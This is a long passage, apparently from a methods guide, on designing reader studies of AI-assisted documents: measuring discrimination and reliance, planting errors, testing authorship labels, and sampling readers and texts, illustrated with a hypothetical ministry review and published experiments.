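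Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who flags three of the four false claims and two of the 16 true ones has a d-prime of 0.67 − (−1.15) = 1.82. The criterion, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values, measures how readily a person flags claims.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) shows why it helps to have both d-prime and the criterion. The training showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, so they might just have learned to answer "AI" more often. But their d-prime rose by 0.36, meaning they got better at telling the images apart, while the criterion moved so little that chance could explain it.

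D-prime can mislead when it is calculated for a single reader of a short memo. The formula fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies a common remedy, adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of claims. With so few false claims, however, a reader who flags nothing would score about 0.6 on the AI memo and about 1.0 on the human one, when the score should be 0 because the reader has no discrimination. The ministry should pool the flags of all readers of a version before calculating d-prime, or use equal numbers of true and false claims.

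### Readers' confidence and the model's own

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these often indicate quite well when it is likely to be wrong, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how much of this information reaches readers. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 for difficult multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' usual explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

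The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Readers were also clearly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

The second set of experiments varied the explanations. People were less confident when an answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure", and more confident when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. This is another reason for the ministry to keep two versions equally long, because officials might trust the longer one more just for its length.

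Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. No participant saw matched wording throughout, so this analysis simulates what such wording might do. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

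The discrimination result is more convincing than the overconfidence result. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants who expected the models to be about as reliable as in everyday use would look overconfident on these questions, for the same reason that Amira does on the AI memo. The models are also several generations old, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment before applying its figures to current models.

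A later and larger experiment found that overconfidence can grow when people see a model's stated confidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but their confidence rose from 67% to 78%, so the gap between the two more than doubled, from about 4 points to 9. When people also saw the model's stated confidence, their own rose to 85%, while their accuracy reached only 70%. This result probably differs from the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues because a model's stated confidence is often too high.

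### Whether the text changed anyone's mind

An official who believes a true claim after reading may have known it all along. In their review of 22 studies of appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis found that ten ignored this problem. These studies judged over-reliance and under-reliance from people's final answers alone. Another ten used two measures that consider only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

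relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong

Suppose an official has ten mistaken beliefs about tutoring that the memo corrects, and she gives up eight of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.8. If the memo also contradicts five of her correct beliefs and she keeps only one, her relative self-reliance is 0.2. She accepted the memo's claims 80 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The other two studies in the review looked at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

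These measures require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. When the advice is a document, the early questions can change how officials read it. Asking only half of each group beforehand would show how large this effect is.

Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on which measures to use, so results from different studies are hard to compare. Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Such studies are weak evidence of how experienced officials treat claims in their own field.

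Attempts to improve reliance often just make people more suspicious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment with 400 people that tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve. We would expect this result if people rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, which would move the criterion but leave d-prime unchanged. A ministry that adds a warning to its AI reviews should therefore check whether officials also stop believing true claims.

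### Planting errors in the text

A good review may contain too few errors to test readers on, so researchers add false statements on purpose, called seeded errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant* with AI explanations of moral judgements. Each explanation went step by step through a situation shown in a picture and a short text, and ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

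Annotators confirmed that the planted error was present in 95.8% of cases and found a second, unintended error in 3.3%. Each of the 800 participants saw only one explanation, so nobody could learn from earlier examples to expect errors. Participants said whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | d-prime (calculated from these rates) | Average trust (1–7) |
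|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 2.22 |

Readers who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, about the same as readers of sound explanations, while those who noticed one gave 1.99. So a high rating can mean either that the text was sound or that the reader missed an error. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI text, and found that responses to invented and accurate words differed only when the reader recognized the error. So people who miss an error don't seem to feel a vague unease that a better trust question could detect.

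Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). This may be specific to moral questions, where people already have opinions. Asking officials beforehand whether they favour tutoring would still be useful, because those who do may examine a favourable review less closely.

Park and colleagues also report that people were less likely to notice errors when explanations had a confident tone. With a confident tone, 40.5% reported an error, compared with 50.4% with a hedged tone, while trust barely changed. These percentages appear to include responses to sound explanations, since they are well below the average for the three kinds of error. Part of the drop could therefore be people reporting fewer errors that weren't there. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people also paid less attention.

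The omission result matters most for designing a test, because missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered explanations from six AI models. A study that plants only contradictions will overstate readers' vigilance. Park and colleagues point out, however, that some participants may have found the missing steps too obvious to need stating. The claim-by-claim method also misses omissions, because there is no sentence to rate. The ministry could instead ask about the conclusion that the omission distorts. For example, if a review leaves out that all the trials took place in secondary schools, the ministry could ask officials how likely it is that the effect has been shown in primary schools.

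Planted errors are more realistic when they come from real drafts. The three unsupported statements in the simplified brain scan report are good models, because they were plausible enough that two specialists missed them. Planting too many errors may prompt readers to start looking for them, and half of the answers that Villavicencio and colleagues showed were wrong by design. One or two errors in a 20-claim memo would be closer to normal reading, but the study would then need more readers. If 200 officials each see one planted error and 40% catch it, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%.

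Researchers can improve the test by rotating the errors between two groups of readers. Half the readers of each version see the correct figure of 8% for absence, and the other half see an incorrect 5%. For the next claim the groups swap, so those who saw the correct figure now see an error. Researchers can then compare confidence in each claim when it is true and when it is false, which controls for some claims being easier to believe than others.

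Researchers who plant errors also have a duty to correct any false beliefs they cause. Telling readers in advance exactly what to look for would ruin the test, but the consent form can say that the texts vary in quality and shouldn't be used for real work. Directly after the test, researchers should give officials a list of every false statement they saw, with the correct version beside it. Collecting the copies is just as important, since a colleague may find the memo in a shared folder a year later. Researchers should never plant an error, such as a wrong drug dose, that could hurt someone who acted on it before the debriefing.

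### Recording what readers check

Readers can also protect themselves by looking things up. To measure this, Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people with degrees but no medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding, and the software logged both. One group saw plain answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

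With plain answers, people opened a link for 56% of the questions. With scores for each step, that fell to 32%, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%. Shading individual words left checking about the same but raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Neither accuracy nor people's confidence in the AI's answers changed reliably in any group. Asking people only about their confidence would therefore have missed the large drop in checking.

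Checking a correct answer takes time and gains little, so less checking is not always worse. People who saw scores for each step searched to check 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones. With plain answers, the overall rate was also 34%. They seem to have saved effort mostly where checking was unnecessary. The ministry should therefore report separately how often officials check false claims and how often they check true ones, as with hits and false alarms.

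Checking and trust also need separate measures because, as *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests, checking may be a routine for some people that has little to do with trust. A finance official may look up every figure in a budget, including those from colleagues she trusts completely. It would be a mistake to treat her checks as distrust or to assume that someone who trusts a review will not check it.

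Logs can also show where checking fails. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that records how people check the statistics in an article against the underlying data. It distinguishes between noticing that a claim needs checking, examining the evidence, and reaching a verdict. An official who never questions a figure needs different help from one who opens the right table and misreads it. Some of the 22 participants started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, while others started with the data or used both together. But they were there to check facts and had the tools beside the text. The ministry would learn more about normal reading by giving officials the review with its usual links, asking them to prepare for a meeting, and logging which sources they open.

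## Telling readers that AI wrote the text

An official who learns that AI helped to write a review may doubt it, check more of its sources or stop reading, even though the text is the same. Researchers therefore have to decide what to tell readers about who wrote the review. If officials know which review involved AI, any difference in their confidence could come from the text, the label or both. The ministry needs to know which in order to decide whether to improve the text, the label or both.

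### Crossing the author with the label

The standard solution is to vary the two separately. Researchers give each review to two groups of readers. One group reads on the cover that an analyst wrote the review without AI, and the other reads that the analyst used AI. Two of the four groups therefore get a false label. Suppose that 400 officials, 100 in each group, report this average confidence in the claims:

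| | Told "without AI" | Told "with AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only text | 74% | 70% |
| AI-assisted text | 82% | 66% |

The text effect is the average difference between the rows, and the label effect is the average difference between the columns:

text effect = ((82 − 74) + (66 − 70)) ÷ 2 = 2 points

label effect = ((70 − 74) + (66 − 82)) ÷ 2 = −10 points

The interaction is how much more the label changes confidence in one text than in the other:

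interaction = (66 − 82) − (70 − 74) = −12 points

If the ministry had used only true labels, it would have compared 66% with 74% and concluded that officials have less confidence in AI-assisted writing. That 8-point gap combines the effects of the text and the label, and the label accounts for all of the loss. Officials who believed that no AI was involved had more confidence in the AI-assisted text than in the text written without AI.

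When the interaction is this large, researchers should report all four averages. The AI-assisted text gained 8 points under one label and lost 4 under the other, so the average text effect of 2 points is far from both. The interaction is also harder to measure. If officials' confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate for the text and label effects, but about 8 for the interaction.

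*Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, used this design with short stories. In the version published in 2026, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Some of the labels were deliberately false. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human, whoever had written them, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*.

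AI-written stories labeled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). AI authorship and a human label each raised ratings, so stories with both would rate highest even if the two effects did not interact. The evidence for the label effect is stronger because each story appeared with both labels, so differences between stories could not have caused it. The effect of AI authorship rests on only three AI stories and three human ones.

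A short story makes no factual claims, so this result applies only indirectly to evidence reviews. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an older experiment with a similar pattern in news. Readers preferred articles they were told a person had written, although computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know who wrote them.

### When readers guess the author

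Some studies compare true labels with no label. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 people with training in machine learning or related fields. The participants judged research paper abstracts in three versions: the original, an AI-edited version of the original, and one that AI wrote from the paper. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers told 36 participants who had written each abstract and asked the other 33 to guess.

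People guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They chose "written entirely by AI" only ten times, although that was true of a third of the abstracts.

Participants later saw all three versions of each abstract and picked a favourite. They chose the AI-edited version 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. This preference came from the participants who saw labels, who chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time. Those without labels had no reliable preference. The participants with labels may have liked the idea of a person and an AI working together more than the resulting text.

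Akpinar and colleagues also conclude that true labels raised trust in all three versions, but their figures support this only for the human and AI-edited abstracts. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust without and with a label was 0.38 and 0.78 for the human abstracts, 0.28 and 0.83 for the AI-edited ones, and 0.51 and 0.54 for those written entirely by AI. The 0.03 difference for the AI-only abstracts was enough to make their average statistically distinguishable from zero, but it isn't evidence that the label had an effect. Readers trusted the AI-only abstracts slightly more than the human ones without labels, but less with them.

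The participants without labels also differed from an official reading an unlabelled review, because the researchers had asked them to detect AI. Their comments suggest that they spent much of their attention looking for signs of it. This guessing may have lowered their trust, which would partly explain why labels seemed to raise it.

The study also compares ratings by who participants believed wrote each abstract. They rated the abstracts they took for human work as clear, complete, engaging and concise. Akpinar and colleagues interpret this as a preference for human authorship, but the abstracts that participants took for AI work scored slightly higher for clarity. The researchers also acknowledge that liking an abstract may have led participants to believe that a person wrote it. Only randomly assigned labels can separate the two explanations.

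### What labels do to factual text

In most experiments, an AI label lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust, apparently because people saw using AI as less legitimate.

The loss of credibility can be small. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four real messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, AI had played no part in the messages, but some participants saw labels saying that AI had generated or edited them. These labels lowered credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment covers only the top row of the crossed table, human-written text. The effect might be larger or smaller for text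 that AI did write.

This experiment also tested comprehension. People who saw an AI label at the start had 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Long and colleagues report this as knowing 17% less of the content, but participants got 79% of the questions right overall, so the loss is only about 3 percentage points. Even so, the label can affect comprehension scores too. In the second history experiment by Karell and colleagues, however, AI summaries kept their advantage when readers knew that AI had written them.

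Readers who give a text lower ratings are not always less persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports this result for messages about public policy. An official might rate a labelled review as less trustworthy and still be persuaded to support tutoring.

### The wording of the label

Part of the penalty seems to depend on what readers think AI did. In two experiments at the University of Zurich, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who saw a headline labeled "AI-generated" assumed that AI had written the whole article (The Decoder, *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*). According to Long and colleagues, the penalty disappeared when Altay and Gilardi defined the label to mean that AI had played a limited role, such as improving clarity.

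Patients also report more trust in AI-written documents when a person reviews them. In March 2024, Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues surveyed 1,010 patients in the US and Europe about documents from clinical trials (*Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share who would have "some" or "a lot" of trust was 43.4% for documents written by AI without human review, 74.7% for AI with human review, and 85.6% for documents written by people without AI. Human review closed about three quarters of the gap between unreviewed AI documents and those written by people.

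Nobody in the survey read a document, so these figures describe attitudes to the label, not to any text. Those attitudes may not be very settled, because two thirds of the same patients agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", which is hard to reconcile with their low trust in unreviewed AI documents. The patients also answered questions about all three kinds of document, which encourages them to rank the three, whereas a patient who receives one labelled letter has nothing to compare it with.

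Changing one word in a label may not be enough to show that AI had a limited role. In the CDC experiment, "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". Longer explanations can lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, average trust was 10.3 without a label, 10.4 with one line about AI and 9.9 with a detailed statement. Trust fell for lifestyle articles but barely changed for political ones.

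Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked people's eyes as they read AI-assisted news. Everyone first read four articles without a label. One group then read eight with a one-line label, and another read the same eight with a detailed label. The group with one-line labels spent about 19% longer looking at the articles and made 18% more eye movements. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a one-line label makes readers wonder what AI did, which a detailed label explains.

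A simpler explanation is that the group with short labels happened to contain slower readers. Without labels, the average viewing time for both groups together was almost exactly halfway between their later averages, and the same was true of eye movements, as one would expect if labels made no difference. Separate first-session figures for the two groups would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give them. Only 30 people had usable eye-tracking data, and the study did not measure trust or comprehension.

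The detailed labels also said that a human journalist had reviewed the article, and they explained how to report errors. If readers responded differently to these labels, the reason could be that reassurance rather than the labels' length. The ministry should test the exact words it plans to print.

Six of the 40 people recruited for this study said they had missed or skipped a label, although the researchers had told them to read it. Prajod and colleagues excluded these six, which makes sense for testing how a label affects people who read it. The ministry should keep such people in its analysis, because some of its officials will skip the label too.

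### Choosing what to tell readers

To find out whether AI-assisted reviews are as well written as human ones, the ministry should hide each review's author from everyone. Readers may still guess correctly. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people who read justifications for choices identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Researchers should therefore ask readers who they think wrote the text, but only at the end, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for clues.

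Readers may also suspect that AI wrote an unlabelled text, so it isn't equivalent to one labelled "human". In the patient survey, 77% believed that at least some companies and universities already used AI to write trial documents for the public. In the CDC experiment, however, unlabelled messages did about as well as messages that denied the use of AI. Readers' assumptions will probably vary by organization and change over time.

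If the ministry instead wants to know the effect of switching to AI-assisted reviews, each version should carry the label it would have in real use. Some labels may be legally required, since the EU's AI Act mandates them for some AI-generated content. This comparison deliberately combines the effects of the text and the label, because officials would see both together.

Comparing three groups would answer both questions. One reads the human-only review as the ministry publishes it now, one reads the AI-assisted review in the same format, and one reads the AI-assisted review with the planned label. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the text, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the label on the AI-assisted text. This design leaves out only the human-only review with an AI label, which the ministry would never publish. Nobody reads a false statement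 about the author, as long as the cover of the unlabelled AI-assisted review doesn't say that the analyst worked alone.

False labels can do harm. In the CDC experiment, one group read all the messages and was then told, falsely, that news reports had caught the agency secretly using AI. These participants rated the CDC half a point less trustworthy, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen an AI label from the start. Officials might react similarly if they learn in a debriefing that their own ministry misled them about who wrote a text, although admitting to an experiment differs from being caught in a cover-up.

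False labels are easier to justify when the readers are strangers, the documents are invented, the interaction is the main question, and an ethics committee has approved the plan. As with planted errors, readers need a general warning beforehand and a full correction afterwards. Researchers should also get a named analyst's consent before presenting the analyst's work as AI-written.

### Lower trust in the right places

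Some people would welcome a loss of trust as healthy caution. Whether it is depends on which claims readers start to doubt. Take the earlier review with ten claims, eight right and two wrong, whose readers were 95% confident in every one, and suppose that the ministry tries two labels:

| | Confidence in the eight right claims | Confidence in the two wrong claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 95% | 95% | 95% |
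| Label A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Label B | 95% | 45% | 85% |

Label A removes readers' overconfidence but leaves them unable to tell correct claims from wrong ones. They lose some justified confidence in eight claims and become slightly more careful about two. With Label B, readers' average confidence is still 5 points too high, but they are far less likely to put a wrong figure in a budget.

The experiments with headlines suggest that ordinary labels work like label A. The nearly 2,000 participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. This is unsurprising, because readers can't tell from "AI-generated" which claims are wrong. The label can help only indirectly, for instance if officials check the figures they plan to use in response to it.

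The ministry can test for this by combining labels with planted errors. Half of the readers of each version would see the label, and researchers would compare how much it lowers confidence in the same claim when it is true and when it is false. A more specific label, stating that AI had extracted the figures in one chapter and that nobody had checked them, would at least show officials where to look, but none of the experiments above tried one.

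## Sampling readers and documents

The result of a reader study applies to the people who took part and the texts they read. Whether it would also hold for the ministry's other officials or its next evidence review depends on how researchers chose the participants and texts.

### Deciding which readers matter

Researchers should recruit from the people who will use the text, rather than from those who are easy to recruit. The ministry can use its staff list, but a hospital has to work out who reads its explanations of scans, including patients' relatives.

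Medicines regulators faced this problem long before AI could write. EU law requires a medicine's package leaflet to reflect consultations with the patients who will use it, and the European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) explains how companies can test the leaflet. The US Food and Drug Administration sometimes requires similar tests for nonprescription drugs, and its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives recommendations for them.

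A representative sample resembles the intended readers in the traits that affect understanding. The most obvious trait is literacy. The FDA warns that education level does not reliably show literacy, so companies should give participants a short reading test instead. If the label contains numbers, the test should also cover numeracy, because someone can read fluently and still not know what a fall from 10 in 100 to 8 in 100 means for a school of 600.

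Prior knowledge depends on the topic. In ReLay, 83% of the participants Chan and colleagues surveyed were familiar with depression but only 6% with nephritis, a kidney disease. The European Commission tells companies to leave doctors, nurses and pharmacists out of leaflet tests because they would make a leaflet look clearer than it is. In the Turin study, AI simplification helped people without a healthcare background about three times as much as those with one.

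The Commission normally accepts a test in one language, as long as the company carefully checks the translations afterward. That reasoning does not apply to a model that writes separately in each language, because each version is a new text.

Regulators and industry disagree about how to treat study participants who have no reason to read the document. The FDA wants label studies to include people whether or not they are interested in the drug, since anyone can buy it. *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability for nonprescription drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked how companies should interpret results from people unlikely to use the product. The question is fair because someone who never has heartburn may not read a heartburn label carefully. The ministry could ask officials whether they expect to use the review, then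 report results separately for those who do and those who don't.

Readers' experience with AI matters when they see a label or use a chatbot. About a third of ReLay's participants used AI tools every day, so they may have been better than most people at getting useful answers from a chatbot. Questions about AI experience belong at the end, like the question about who wrote the text.

### Where to find readers

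| Source | Cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability panel: people invited at random from a nearly complete list, such as postal addresses | High | Many people decline, and those who agree may be keener readers |
| Quota sample: volunteers recruited until each age or education group is full | Moderate | Matches the population only on the traits with quotas |
| Crowd workers: people who do paid tasks online | Low | Used to screens and tests, and some click through |
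| Students | Very low | Young, and practised at reading and exams |
| People recruited where they would use the text | Staff time and permissions | Reflects one site, and misses people who never come |

A randomized comparison stays fair when the sample is skewed, because both versions get the same kind of reader. The skew becomes a problem when the gain from one version depends on a trait that the sample over-represents. Education and prior knowledge seem to be such traits, since AI simplification helped least in the studies whose readers already understood the original well.

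Researchers often use crowd workers because they are cheap. Guo and colleagues paid participants $1 for each summary they read and judged, or about $1,750 for all 1,750 readings before platform fees. Almost a quarter of the readings were incomplete. Chan and colleagues paid $8 an hour for an average of 88 minutes, or about $12 per person.

Recruiting on site gives more relevant readers, but researchers still have to choose among the people who are there. In Alabed and colleagues' meta-analysis of simplified radiology reports, eight studies recruited patients when they were having a scan or a doctor was ordering one. Four took whoever was convenient, three took every eligible patient in turn, and one chose at random. A receptionist who picks the patients will probably avoid those who look frightened or struggle with the form. Approaching everyone who arrives on randomly chosen days prevents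 this and takes little extra effort.

The ministry doesn't need to sample the 400 officials because it could invite them all. It could still run out of readers, because someone who has answered questions about one version can't read the next as a new reader would. After a pilot and two rounds of revision, it may have to recruit officials from another ministry.

### Who took part in existing studies

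The 387 lay readers in the radiology meta-analysis come from only 14 of the 38 studies. Half of those 14 studies had 17 lay readers or fewer. Only ten studies reported education and two reported ethnicity, while four gave no details about the people who judged the reports. Alabed and colleagues note that 40% of UK adults struggle with health information, so a typical group of 17 would include about seven who do. That is too few to analyze separately, even if researchers had identified them.

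Guo and colleagues' sample was larger but well educated. Of the 150 participants, 75% had at least a bachelor's degree, roughly twice the share among American adults, and 17% had a master's or doctorate. Only one person had not finished high school. The participants' average age was 37, compared with 50 in the radiology studies that reported age, and 95% always spoke English at home. The advantage that Guo and colleagues found for human summaries therefore provides little evidence about older patients or people who find reading difficult.

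Of ReLay's 397 recruits, 128 met the criteria and completed a long survey about themselves. That drop was partly deliberate, because the researchers were screening out people with medical training. The later drop from 128 to 50 is more worrying, because people chose to leave, and those who found the texts hard had the most reason to.

The 50 who stayed had less formal education than Guo and colleagues' participants, and their most common highest qualification was from high school. Yet all 50 correctly answered a question about risk reduction, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they may be more health-literate than the general population. This supports the FDA's warning about using education as a stand-in for literacy. It also means the study can't show how personalized summaries work for people who struggle with numbers.

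### How regulators test labels and leaflets

| | FDA label study | European Commission's example of a leaflet test |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | No fixed number, but enough for a reliable answer, including for low-literacy readers | 20, after a pilot with three to six others |
| Format | Interview or written questionnaire | Face-to-face interview of up to 45 minutes |
| Questions | On the messages that matter most for safe use | Usually 12 to 15 |
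| Pass mark | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above a target set in advance | At least 16 of 20 readers succeed on every question |

The European Commission sets the pass mark at 81%, because 90% of readers should find the information and 90% of those should understand it. Companies test ten people at a time, revising the leaflet until a group of ten does well, and then test ten more people on the same text. They may use other methods if they can justify them. In *Clinical Trial Results Summary for Laypersons*, Raynor used this cycle on a summary of trial results, so it also suits the kind of document that AI now writes.

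Twenty readers are enough to reveal a confusing paragraph, but not to show that 80% of patients understand the leaflet. If 16 of 20 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Under the FDA's rule, that result would pass only if the company had set its target below 56%. With a target of 80%, 168 correct answers from 200 readers (84%) would fail, because the interval starts at about 78%. The same percentage from 500 readers would just pass.

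The European Commission does not let companies average scores across questions, and a reader study of AI text should follow the same rule for its most important questions. Suppose 20 people answer 12 questions about a medicine, and the only mistakes are that ten people get the dose wrong. The average score is 96%, even though half the people might take the wrong amount.

However, the rule limits how many readers can fail each question but doesn't limit how many questions one reader can fail. With 15 questions and four failures allowed on each, the leaflet could pass even if all 20 readers got three answers wrong. It would also pass if the same four readers got every answer wrong, and those four might be the only ones with poor literacy.

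Both tests judge a single text against a fixed standard instead of comparing it with an alternative. According to Al-Faruque, the trade group CHPA objects that the FDA often ignores how badly people already understand and use prescription drugs. The objection has some merit, because a label that 75% of people understand may be an improvement on current practice. But a comparison alone can't show whether a text is good enough. If 50% of patients understand the AI letter's main warning and 35% understand the doctor's, the AI letter is better, but neither is good enough to send. The ministry needs a comparison to choose between its two reviews and a minimum standard to decide whether to publish either.

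The details of the European requirement may change. New EU pharmaceutical legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Under a draft from the Council of the European Union, a new directive would replace the one on which the leaflet rules are based.

### Enough low-literacy readers

The FDA asks that the share of low-literacy readers in a sample match the national share, which can conflict with its other request, that the sample include enough of them to give a separate result. It defines low-literacy readers as those who read at about the level of an American nine- to fourteen-year-old.

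Suppose 15% of a hospital's patients have low literacy. A representative sample of 200 then includes 30 of them. If 21 of the 30 (70%) understand a warning, the confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use. With 100 such readers, it would run from about 60% to 78%. The hospital could therefore recruit 100 low-literacy patients and 100 others, then use weighting to correct the overall average:

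weight = group's share of the real readers ÷ group's share of the sample

Each low-literacy reader gets a weight of 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3, and everyone else gets 0.85 ÷ 0.5 = 1.7. If 70% of the first group and 90% of the second understand the warning, the raw average is 80% and the weighted average is 87%. The weighted average is the better estimate for the hospital's patients as a whole, but it is less precise, roughly as if the hospital had tested 134 patients instead of 200, because some answers count far more than others.

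Weighting can't make up for people missing from a sample. If one in ten intended readers had not finished high school, the single such person in Guo and colleagues' sample would have to count as 15 people. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody measured. A crowd worker who left school early but answers surveys every day is probably a more practised reader than a patient with the same schooling.

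### When the average hides harm

Suppose the AI version of a letter adds risk figures, which most patients find helpful but patients with low literacy misread:

| | Share of patients | Score with human letter | Score with AI letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| All patients | 100% | 66% | 72% |

The hospital would see a gain of six points and might switch to the AI letter, even though the patients who already understood least would then understand even less. To catch this, the hospital has to decide before the study which groups to examine and recruit enough people from each.

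Knowledgeable readers can be poorly served too. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with about 200 crowd workers each. Participants read three summaries of scientific papers, each at a different level of difficulty. Experts wrote the summaries for the first experiment, and language models wrote those for the other two. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest version. People who knew more had a similar experience with all three, but they skipped more of the simplest one, most often the section on the study's limitations.

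Part of the reason might be that simple summaries contained less to read. But in the third experiment, August and colleagues tried to keep the details and explain them, and knowledgeable readers still skipped more. The experiments focused on reading experience and skipping, so they don't show how much understanding readers lost. Still, readers who skip a new study's limitations can't work them out from general knowledge of its field.

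This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's advice that information that the least able readers can use will benefit everyone. The advice makes sense for a leaflet, where every patient needs the same instructions. It is less safe for an evidence review, because colleagues may seek advice from the official who knows most about tutoring, and that official may have skipped the caveats.

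### Documents are a sample too

A study that shows one letter to thousands of readers has a sample of only one letter, so its results may not hold for other letters. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about experiments on language, in which researchers tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. He called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers who ignore differences between items can mistake a quirk of the few they chose for a general effect. In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists were still making this mistake with items such as photographs of faces, and recommended statistical models that treat both the people and the items as samples.

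In the ministry's example, officials scored one point higher with the AI-assisted review, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4. That interval applies only to this pair of texts. Suppose the gain varies from one review to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point, as it might if AI handles some subjects better than others. If each official reads one text and half get each version, the uncertainty about AI-assisted reviews in general is:

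standard error = √(variance of the gain between reviews ÷ number of reviews + 4 × variance between readers ÷ number of readers)

With scores that have a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, a measured gain of one point would have these intervals:

| Reviews | Officials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 1 | 4,000 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

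Adding seven reviews makes an inconclusive result fairly clear, whereas recruiting ten times as many officials makes almost no difference. The standard deviation of 1 point is an assumption that can't be checked by studying a single review.

By this standard, much of the evidence on AI text is limited. The Turin researchers used one letter, Stephan and colleagues used one document of each kind, and the second history experiment by Karell and colleagues covered two events. Guo and colleagues did much better. They randomly selected 50 abstracts from more than 63,000 that had human-written plain-language summaries, so their sample supports conclusions about biomedical papers in that collection, whose journals publish such summaries. They also treated both readers and abstracts as samples when they analyzed how ratings related to scores, though they used a simpler paired test to compare the human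 and AI versions.

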